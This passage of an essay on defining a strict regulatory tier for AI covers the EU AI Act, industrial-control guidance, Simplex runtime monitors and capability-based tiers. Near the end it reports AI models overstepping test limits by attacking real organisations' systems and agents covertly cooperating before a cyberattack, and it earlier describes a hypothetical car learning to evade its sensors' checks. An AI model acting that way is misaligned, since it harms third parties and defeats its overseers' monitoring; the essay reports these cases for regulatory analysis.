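- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment.
- It prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people can't use these exemptions. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, subject to supervision by the authorities. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, but notes that there is no separate assessment of whether an exempt system is dangerous.

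The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. The Act does not ban these systems or require a provable design, and a large neural network can meet all the requirements without anyone proving a bound on the harm it might do. The Act shows how a legislature might define a strict tier, but its requirements for that tier mostly concern process and documentation.

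Even these demands have been hard to put into force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one, on quality management. Standards for provable designs would probably take longer, since far fewer engineers know how to build or check such designs.

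The amendments also reduce what the line covers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery moves to a part of Annex I where the machinery law, rather than the AI Act, will set most of the requirements. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes effect in August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before this change, so some of its examples may no longer apply.

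The Act's list of high-risk uses is a poor guide to which uses could cause a catastrophe, because much of it is meant to protect people's rights. It includes marking exams and sorting job applications. The Act excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes, and the European Commission leaves safety components in nuclear power production out of the electricity category because other laws cover them. These choices have legal reasons, but a strict tier based on the list would include exam marking and omit reactor protection.

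### The 2025 guidance for industrial control

A narrower scheme covers *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including agencies from six allied countries, published it in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document uses a standard model that divides a plant into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices.

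| Level | What is there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
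| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis that detects threats |

The guidance is voluntary, and its table describes what companies do or might do without forbidding anything. CISA and its partners make their firmest statement in a separate list of risks, where they write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants because the models can invent plausible but false answers. They also advise operators to keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment and to have a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

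CISA's guidance draws the line by the kind of model as well as its place in the plant. A small trained model may run at level 1, next to the machinery, and help to maintain a safe state. This is sensible if engineers can test a small model on one narrow task far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. But CISA asks for testing and monitoring, not a guarantee, so its guidance would not meet the strict tier's requirements.

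Advice can cross the levels more easily than commands can. Suppose a language model on the business network reads maintenance records and recommends leaving a relief valve until next year. The model has no connection to the valve, but if the engineers follow its advice, it has in effect made a safety decision. CISA suggests sending data out of the plant's network so that AI systems need no lasting access to that network. This stops a model from issuing commands but not from giving bad advice. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed.

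This kind of oversight is easy to make. CISA's own worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk CISA lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. CISA doesn't mention that the system could also miss a failing generator.

### How well the lines sort real systems

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tested a draft of the AI Act on 106 AI systems from company departments such as personnel, finance and customer service. Its study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk. The class of the other 40 percent was unclear. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems to be high-risk.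 Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

The sample was not random, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI systems in general. The unclear cases are more informative, because in them people who had studied the law could not work out how to apply it. Marc Hauer and colleagues had similar trouble when they classified AI products and projects from a German database under the Act's first draft, in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30 percent of them, and reported that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

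The Commission's non-binding 2026 draft guidelines answer many such questions with worked examples. They also show how much the answer can depend on facts outside the AI system. For example, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a national government has formally identified its operator as critical. The government does not have to tell suppliers which operators it has identified, so a company that sells the same pressure monitor to two waterworks may not know which sale brings it under the rules.

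Whether a system is high-risk also depends on backup equipment. The European Commission counts AI that detects worn parts as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. Yet it places a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. On a pipeline with poor safety systems, the same software could be high-risk. This is reasonable engineering, but an inspector has to look at the whole installation rather than rely on the field of use.

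Other examples depend on fine distinctions between tasks. AI that flags signs of a life-threatening condition in an emergency call is high-risk, but AI that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords is not, because it doesn't evaluate the call. Yet if the transcript changes "he isn't breathing" to "he is breathing", the call-taker may still send the ambulance too late.

### A scheduling tool in a hospital

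A system that decides which patients an emergency department should see first is high-risk. The European Commission places tools that book medical appointments outside the emergency-care category because they have nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies. It also excludes a tool that estimates recovery times for managing beds.

Suppose an update makes the booking tool schedule people with suspected cancer after people who need routine check-ups. Each patient still gets an appointment and has no reason to complain, so the hospital notices only months later, when some of the tumours have become untreatable. Booking appointments looks like clerical work, but an error in it can do irreversible harm.

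Cancer screening raises the same problem. The European Commission considers a system that invites people to screening high-risk if it also decides who is eligible. It does not consider a system high-risk if it only identifies people who need preventive care and its output does not determine eligibility. If either system overlooks someone, that person may miss an early diagnosis.

It would make more sense for a regulator to classify hospital systems by what happens to a patient when the tool is wrong, and how long it takes before someone notices, than to put them all in the strict tier. Putting them all there would require a guarantee even for the software that books physiotherapy. Under the narrower rule, a booking tool could stay outside the tier if a nurse reviewed its queue every morning, but would be inside if nobody checked it.

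### Security software and the July 2024 outage

Some software belongs to no particular field. Falcon, the CrowdStrike program that caused the July 2024 outage, monitors computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and shops for intruders. It runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

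The faulty file was not a trained model, but security companies also use trained models to detect intruders, and a faulty update to one could spread just as quickly. This raises the question of how the AI Act would classify a program like Falcon if its detection system were AI.

AI security software like that behind the July 2024 outage would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The critical infrastructure category in Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air travel or hospitals. Even in a power company, the European Commission does not count AI that serves only cybersecurity purposes as a safety component. In the products covered by Annex I, however, cybersecurity AI can count if its failure could endanger people or property. The same security program might therefore be high-risk inside a medical device but not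 in a power station's control room. Ordinary office computers and check-in desks are not Annex I safety products. For Annex I products, the Commission also does not count purely financial losses or inconvenience as danger, and those made up most of the harm in July 2024.

A list of fields won't identify every system whose failure would be catastrophic. Falcon became critical because so many important organisations had installed it, and no description of its task would have revealed that. A defender of the Act could fairly answer that its purpose is to protect health, safety and rights, and that other EU laws deal with cybersecurity.

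### Many low-stakes uses of one model

A shared trained model can create the same dependence even if no single customer is important. Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI to draft discharge letters, and on any day each clinic's system has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving drug allergies out of the letters. On average, one clinic a day has the problem.

If the clinics use separate systems that fail independently, ten or more of them will have the problem on the same day about once every 25,000 years. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 will have the problem on the same day about once every 2.7 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the risk at each clinic, so a regulator who looks at one clinic at a time sees no difference. A regulator who applied the Dutch guideline for hazardous sites would judge the shared model to be worse, because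 the guideline gives large accidents extra weight.

Researchers call reliance on the same model or algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that it can do harm even when nothing breaks down. They considered firms that choose from the same pool of job applicants. An algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than any one firm's staff, so each firm does better by adopting it. But if every firm adopts it, they all make the same mistakes, and an applicant it underrates gets no independent assessment. The average quality of the people hired can then be lower than if the firms had kept their less accurate methods.

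Buying from different suppliers solves only part of the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Sharing a wrong answer on a test is very different from 1,000 hospitals failing together. Still, an engineer can't treat two models as independent just because they come from different suppliers. Knight and Leveson found something similar with separately written programs.

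### Harms that accumulate without a disaster

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether a catastrophe must begin with a single major failure. In the usual picture, which she calls *decisive* risk, a very capable AI system escapes human control, or someone uses it to cause a disaster, and the harm to humanity is abrupt and overwhelming. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover. Manipulation reduces trust in public information, cyberattacks weaken infrastructure, and economic disruption leaves governments with fewer resources. A shock that the society could once have survived then causes it to collapse.

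The systems in this story could all be outside high-stakes fields. A recommendation program that makes each user slightly angrier does little harm to any one person, and its developer could truthfully report no serious accidents. SB 53 covers only single incidents, so it would not cover this kind of harm.

It is hard to say how likely such a collapse is, because Kasirzadeh offers a hypothesis and a scenario, not a measured rate. Societies often adapt to gradual harm, and institutions can repair some of the damage as it builds up, which they cannot do after a sudden disaster. The difficulty for the strict tier remains even if the risk is moderate, because a safety guarantee normally covers one system and one specification. If a regulator required a guarantee for the recommendation program, engineers would need a precise limit on how much one program may contribute to public distrust and a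 world model that predicted the effect, and nobody has either. Taxes, competition law or limits on advertising might do more good than a proof.

### Lines that follow dependence and scale

Supporters of a division by use can reply that they need not rely only on a list of sectors. They can also ask how many people and organisations depend on a system, how quickly they could replace it, and whether they would all lose it at once. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical when many financial firms rely on it and would struggle to switch. A similar test would have covered Falcon, and would cover the shared letter-writing model. It would not cover the booking tool in a single hospital, which needs the test of consequences and delay.

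The reply works for sudden failures that spread through a shared supplier. It is less useful for accumulated harm, since an engineer who knows that a billion people use a recommendation program still doesn't know what to prove about it. It also makes the strict tier harder to meet, because the systems most people depend on include the large general-purpose models, and nobody knows how to give those an assurable design. A strict rule based on scale would therefore cover the products that the division was meant to exempt.

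Regulators can avoid some of this cost by reducing dependence on these systems. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a small group of computers first, most of its customers would have been unharmed, and the company later promised to release such updates in stages. A hospital that can go back to writing its own discharge letters for a week can use a model without proof that it will never fail, as long as the hospital notices when it does and has enough staff who still know how to do the work.

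## Dividing by component: a trained model inside a verified safety limit

A regulator can also apply the strict tier to only part of a machine. In the insulin pump, the strict tier would cover the dose limiter but not the trained model that proposes the dose. Engineers have long divided machines this way to contain software that is too complicated to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the list, so it cannot add, change or delete items, and then check in one pass that the result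 is in order. If the result is out of order or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, however the fast program works.

A moving machine often can't check whether a command is correct. Sha's rule is to check whether the machine could still be rescued after carrying it out. That takes four parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the difficult work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
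- The *backup controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe from certain starting states.
- The *recoverable set* contains those states.
- The *switch* checks each command from the advanced controller. If the command would take the machine out of the recoverable set, the backup controller takes over.

A driverless warehouse truck, for example, must not hit a wall. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. The recoverable set is every combination of speed and position in which the wall is at least that far away. The switch runs ten times a second.

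The truck is travelling at 10 metres per second, 11.2 metres from the wall, when the trained model proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later the truck would have 10.19 metres left, but at its new speed of 10.2 metres per second it would need 10.40 metres to stop. The switch therefore blocks the command, and the truck brakes to a halt 1.2 metres from the wall. If the model had proposed keeping the truck at the same speed, the truck would have had 10.2 metres left and needed 10 to stop, so the switch would have allowed it.

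The switch checks only a tenth of a second ahead, but the guarantee covers the whole journey because the truck starts in the recoverable set and every permitted command keeps it there. Whenever the switch refuses a command, the backup controller can still stop the truck safely. Engineers solved the harder problem of whether the truck can avoid the wall indefinitely when they worked out the set.

The proof holds only if the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup controller or use up the processor time it needs. The braking figure also assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 16.7 metres to stop from the same speed and will hit the wall. A cautious designer would assume a wet floor all year, but the truck would then brake far too early on most days. If the limits are tight enough, the trained model does little more than the limiter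 would do alone, so there is no reason to buy it.

### When nobody can verify the backup

The recoverable set is easy to find for one truck and one wall. It is much harder to find for a group of drones avoiding one another, and the controllers that handle such problems best are hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues replace the advance proof about the backup controller with checks made while the system runs, so both controllers can be treated as black boxes.

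In this variant the backup controller supplies a plan, a short series of commands that ends in a state where the machine can safely stay, such as standing still. At each step a checker predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the advanced controller's next command and then followed the plan. If the whole path is safe, the machine carries out that one command and the checker stores the plan. If the path is unsafe, or the backup controller finds no plan, the machine follows the last stored plan, which the checker has already found safe. For the truck, the path lasts about two seconds, and the checker does not need to predict any further because the truck has stopped by then.

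If the checker's predictions are sound, a poor backup controller can't cause a crash under this scheme. It only makes the machine stop more often. The hard part becomes making sound predictions, which have to cover everything nearby that might move during those two seconds.

### Monitors that miss some errors

The truck's switch catches every dangerous command while its assumptions hold, however often the trained model is wrong. Many runtime monitors are weaker because they look for signs of a mistake and sometimes miss one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international guidance on AI in safety functions, describes monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, outputs beyond a known boundary, or unusual activity inside the network. Its text is also the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

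Suppose a trained model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the rate of dangerous failures is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours,

which is right at the limit for SIL 3. The attraction is that engineers can test the two figures separately. With 95 percent confidence in each, they need 3,000 hours in which the model makes no error and 30,000 staged errors that the monitor catches. Testing the whole system to the same limit would take 30 million hours.

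The multiplication fails if the same conditions defeat both parts. Let one error in 100 come from low sun that dazzles a camera which the model and the monitor share, and let the monitor miss half of those errors. Its overall chance of missing an error is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

and the system fails dangerously about once in 196,000 hours. That is 51 times as often as before, and only good enough for SIL 1. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year, one dangerous failure every five years becomes ten a year. Staged errors would not reveal the problem unless someone thought to stage them in low sun.

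Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor its own sensors and building it by a different method. Using a second neural network as the monitor is riskier, because separately developed language models often make the same mistakes. Training can also create an overlap. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes a hypothetical car that is penalised in training for driving too close to other vehicles and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. If developers penalise a model whenever its monitor raises an alarm, they may teach it to make errors that the monitor doesn't detect.

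Updates also cause trouble, because developers often adapt a model with further training, which changes its weights. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes earlier validation obsolete. The truck's manufacturer could install a new model without redoing the proof, because the proof covers any command. A manufacturer that relies on the multiplication has to measure both figures again, since the new model may make different errors and the monitor may miss more of them.

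### The cost of switching needlessly

A monitor can also raise false alarms. If it checks the model ten times a second and gives one false alarm in a million checks, it takes over needlessly about once every 28 hours, or 36 times for each real error. In a warehouse, a needless stop wastes a few minutes. On a motorway, a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. If one such stop in 10,000 injures someone, needless stops cause an injury about every 280,000 hours, which is 36 times as often as the monitor misses a real error, so a more sensitive monitor could make this car more dangerous.

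False alarms also tempt people to weaken the monitor. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that Volvo had fitted the car with automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. To reduce false alarms, Uber's software also delayed hard braking for a second after it detected an emergency.

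Designers managed this in the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force began equipping in 2014 with a system that prevents it from flying into the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller. The computer keeps predicting the path of one fixed escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until the last moment because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting ordinary low flying. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out in hard turns.

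This is good evidence that a simple backup can rescue a complicated controller from a single, well-defined hazard. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because a trained model may have learned to fly as close to the limit as the computer allows, whereas a pilot who has blacked out is not searching for gaps in the terrain map.

Sha's example of a fielded system is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs best. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha reports no failure rates. The division depends on the sensors, because a proven backup controller is little help if it acts on the same false reading as the normal one. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because the unit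 that supplies motion data had started using readings from an accelerometer that had already failed. The crew landed safely.

### How the standards treat the trained part

IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels (SILs), barely covers AI. Its 2010 edition has one entry about using AI to correct faults, in a table of software design techniques. The entry is neutral at SIL 1 and marked "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* presents this as advice against AI in general above SIL 1, which is broader than the entry. Under either reading, the mark is not a ban. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that the standard strongly advises against a technique marked this way, and that an engineer who uses it anyway should justify the choice.

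Dividing the system avoids much of the problem. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes how to do this under the existing rules. The engineers must make the monitor sufficiently independent of the trained model, then look for any cause that could disable both and any failure that could spread from one to the other, and remove what they find. They can then treat the model as having no safety role. The monitor takes over the integrity level that the model would have needed, so the engineers need as much evidence as before, but they need it for the monitor, where they can produce it.

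TR 5469 makes finer distinctions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II they need additional methods, and for Class III nobody knows methods that would reduce the risk enough. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the trained network itself is in Class II or III. The second distinction is how the system uses the AI:

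| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but only in a role such as diagnosis |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that can't decide automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
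| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated well enough to have no effect on it |

Class III technology has no recognised route to approval at levels A1 to C, but at level D existing methods are enough for all three classes. A manufacturer that wants to put a large neural network in a dangerous machine therefore has a strong reason to argue for level D.

Whether it succeeds should depend on the kind of monitor. TR 5469 gives an example of level C in which an AI technique changes how often a safety system has to act. Any model behind a limiter does that to some degree. But the proof for the truck covers every possible command, so the model's error rate does not affect the guarantee, and level D seems right. By contrast, the monitor that misses one error in 10,000 gives an acceptable result only because the model errs just once in 1,000 hours. That model contributes to the safety claim,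 so a label saying the model has no effect would be hard to defend.

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that an ordinary algorithm consults, for example to make a prediction. A neural network that steers an aircraft issues commands and receives feedback on their effects through sensors, so he concludes that the guidance does not apply to such controllers as written. His objection to the general description is fair, but TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example, and its chapter on architecture covers AI controllers held within limits.

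TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will set them. BSI, the British standards body, says the existing standards lack comprehensive requirements for AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 covers, among other things, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. IEC 61508 is also getting a third edition, whose scope includes a clarification on AI. The final text of its second part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, was ready for formal approval in May 2026.

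### Functions that nobody can specify

Engineers can build a limiter only for a hazard they can write down, such as glucose below 70 or a wall closer than the stopping distance. Salay and colleagues studied ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and found that it assumes a full specification for every component. Engineers are supposed to check each stage of the design against that specification and trace it back to the hazards. A set of training examples can't serve as the specification because it is always incomplete.

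Better data might narrow that gap, but some functions may have no full specification. Recognising a pedestrian is the standard example. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. A rule about upright figures on two legs leaves out a person in a wheelchair. If the rule is extended to wheelchairs, it still leaves out a child on a sledge, and nobody can say when the list is complete.

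Salay and colleagues suggest using partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A simple program can then reject taller detections. This removes some false alarms, but it doesn't address the dangerous error, which is a pedestrian the model misses. They also suggest running several recognisers built from different models and training data, and treating disagreement as a warning. This helps to the extent that the recognisers fail independently.

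Engineers can sometimes avoid having to identify an object as a person. TR 5469 mentions industrial standards that break the detection of a person down into measurable functions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a set tolerance. Around a factory robot, a designer can go further and stop the machine for any object above a certain size. The robot will sometimes stop for a cardboard box, but this causes little trouble. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag and cloud of steam would be unusable, and dangerous to the traffic behind it. On the road, the trained model's classification of the object therefore becomes part of the safety function, and the small verified program can't replace it.

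Salay and colleagues recommend a division by component. They would allow the standard to require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully. For functions such as perception, they would permit machine learning and relax the requirement for a complete specification, but set requirements for training data and fault tolerance instead. They would also discourage *end-to-end* designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because these leave no separate components to check. This is practical advice for an industry that wants cars to perceive their surroundings, but it is a serious concession for the strict tier, because the component that decides whether someone is in the road would have no guarantee.

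### Advice to a doctor

Medical advice is hard to limit for a similar reason. A small program can check a recommended prescription against a maximum dose and the patient's recorded allergies, so it would catch a tenfold overdose. But it would miss the error if the model told a doctor that a headache needs no scan when the patient is bleeding into the brain. That advice contains no number to compare with a limit, and whether it is wrong depends on facts that may not be in the record. A program that could reliably detect the mistake would need most of the medical knowledge the trained model was meant to supply.

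There is also no obvious backup. The system could decline to answer and refer the doctor to a specialist, which works in a large hospital on a weekday. In a rural clinic at night, giving no answer may do as much harm as giving a mediocre one. The limiter on prescriptions is still worth having, because overdoses are common and the check is easy to run. But its guarantee covers only the dose, so a hospital that described the whole adviser as verified would mislead its doctors.

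### Where stopping is dangerous

The truck is an easy case because a stationary truck is safe. Many machines can't be made safe by stopping them. A ventilator that shuts down when its controller malfunctions may kill the patient, and an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. The backup controller for such a machine has to do a reduced version of the job for as long as necessary, and engineers have to prove that it can. The secondary controller on the 777 is one example, available because Boeing had spent decades learning to fly large jets with simpler control laws.

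Sometimes a manufacturer uses a neural network because no simpler controller can do the job. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. One aim was to let the pilot keep flying normally after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. A backup controller designed for an intact aircraft may be useless after such damage, and its recoverable set no longer describes the damaged aircraft. Ladkin quotes NASA engineers who described verifying such networks by simulating the controller in a very large number of randomly chosen conditions. The test flights had a human pilot on board and took place over a nearly empty part of the Mojave Desert.

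## Dividing by how capable the model is

A general-purpose model that can plan, write software and break into computers may do serious harm wherever it runs, including in the laboratory where its developer is still testing it. People who want to define the strict tier by capability consider this the main danger, and they think neither a dose limiter nor a list of high-stakes fields addresses it. The limiter protects one machine against a hazard that engineers have specified, and the list covers only systems intended for those fields.

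### Hazards before release

Incidents in 2026 give this argument some support. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's public models have. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

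In four other incidents, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A second search, of about 481 million, found no further cases as serious. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when its agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

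A list of high-stakes uses such as hospitals and power stations would not have covered these tests. But the harm was far from catastrophic, and the models could cause it only because they had reached the internet. A supporter of division by use could therefore treat AI testing as another high-stakes field, with strict rules for the laboratory. That would help, but the rules would still have to depend on capability, since nobody would demand the same precautions for testing a spam filter as for testing a highly capable model.

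The danger is also hard to undo once a model has been trained. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a company that has spent heavily on a model is under pressure to use it, and that others have a reason to steal it. He therefore wants some decisions made before training starts, and he faults the EU's AI Act for not preventing companies from developing the most dangerous systems.

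### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The most detailed scheme of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

- *Autonomy* is strong if the system can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
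- *Generality* is strong if it works across a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new ones.
- *Intelligence* is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

The count determines the first four risk tiers, and the amount of computation determines the last.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Needed before training | Needed before release |
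|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None of the properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One property | Nothing | *Qualitative guarantee:* national authorities audit the system, including by trying to provoke failures |
| RT2 | Two properties | Registration with a national authority | *Quantitative guarantee:* authorities approve the developer's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
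| RT3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | *Formal guarantee:* authorities certify a formal verification that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the limit | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the limit |

An RT1 audit can report what the auditors tried and what went wrong, but an RT2 developer has to quantify the risk. The Future of Life Institute compares this with American nuclear plants, whose operators, it writes, must show a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit on reactor core damage as once in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times looser. Nuclear engineers can work from decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI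 developers have nothing comparable for a new model. RT3 is stricter still, requiring the developer to prove that the system will never resist being turned off.

The compute limits apply to computation, which regulators can count. By Aguirre's rough figures, a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 running at full speed would perform about 10²⁰ a second and reach a total of 10²⁷ in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. Few companies can make or buy chips on that scale, so enforcement would involve only a handful of firms. Aguirre wrote that, as of March 2025, no developer had yet trained a system with 10²⁷ operations.

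A fixed compute limit permits more capable models as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for language models, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 98 in five years. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then match one that the original limit would have forbidden. Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the limit, and he accepts that compute may eventually stop being a useful measure.

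### Four systems in the scheme

The Future of Life Institute classifies several systems itself, and its definitions settle most of the others.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| A driverless car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives | RT1 or RT2 |
| OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024 | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT2 |
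| A leading model of late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT3 or RT4 |

Counting produces some awkward results. If the driverless car drives worse than an expert, its manufacturer needs only an audit. Once it drives as well as an expert, it moves up a tier and the manufacturer must quantify the risk, although the improvement has presumably made the car safer. Another awkward result is that Google DeepMind's MuZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, ranks at least as high as o3, because the institute lists it as both general and intelligent.

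Counting strong properties can also put a system in too low a tier. A narrow model with expert skill at designing viruses would have only one strong property, so it would be in RT1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre suggests moving such a system to a higher tier even if it is passive. That is sensible, but it makes the tier depend partly on the field of use, which the scheme was supposed to replace.

Claude Mythos 5 is a fair example of a leading model of late 2026. It is at least as general as o3 and at least as good at expert tasks, and its unsanctioned attacks on real systems involved many unsupervised steps, so it has all three properties. To release it, Anthropic would need formal verification that it is controllable and robust to malicious use. Nobody can verify a network of that size, so this requirement amounts to a ban. If the model also exceeds the compute limit, Anthropic could not have trained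 it at all. Leading developers generally don't publish their compute figures, so outsiders cannot tell which tier applies.

When the institute published its scheme in February 2025, RT3 was a strict tier for future systems, and a government could have adopted it without withdrawing any product. Now that tier would contain the industry's main products. The institute would probably accept that result, because it argues that controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits of AI and that its standards would drive companies to invent safer designs.

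A developer could try to leave RT3 by removing one property, for example by reducing the model's autonomy with a requirement that a person approve every action. A customer could then write a short program that approves everything automatically. Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. The institute's definition doesn't include that wording.

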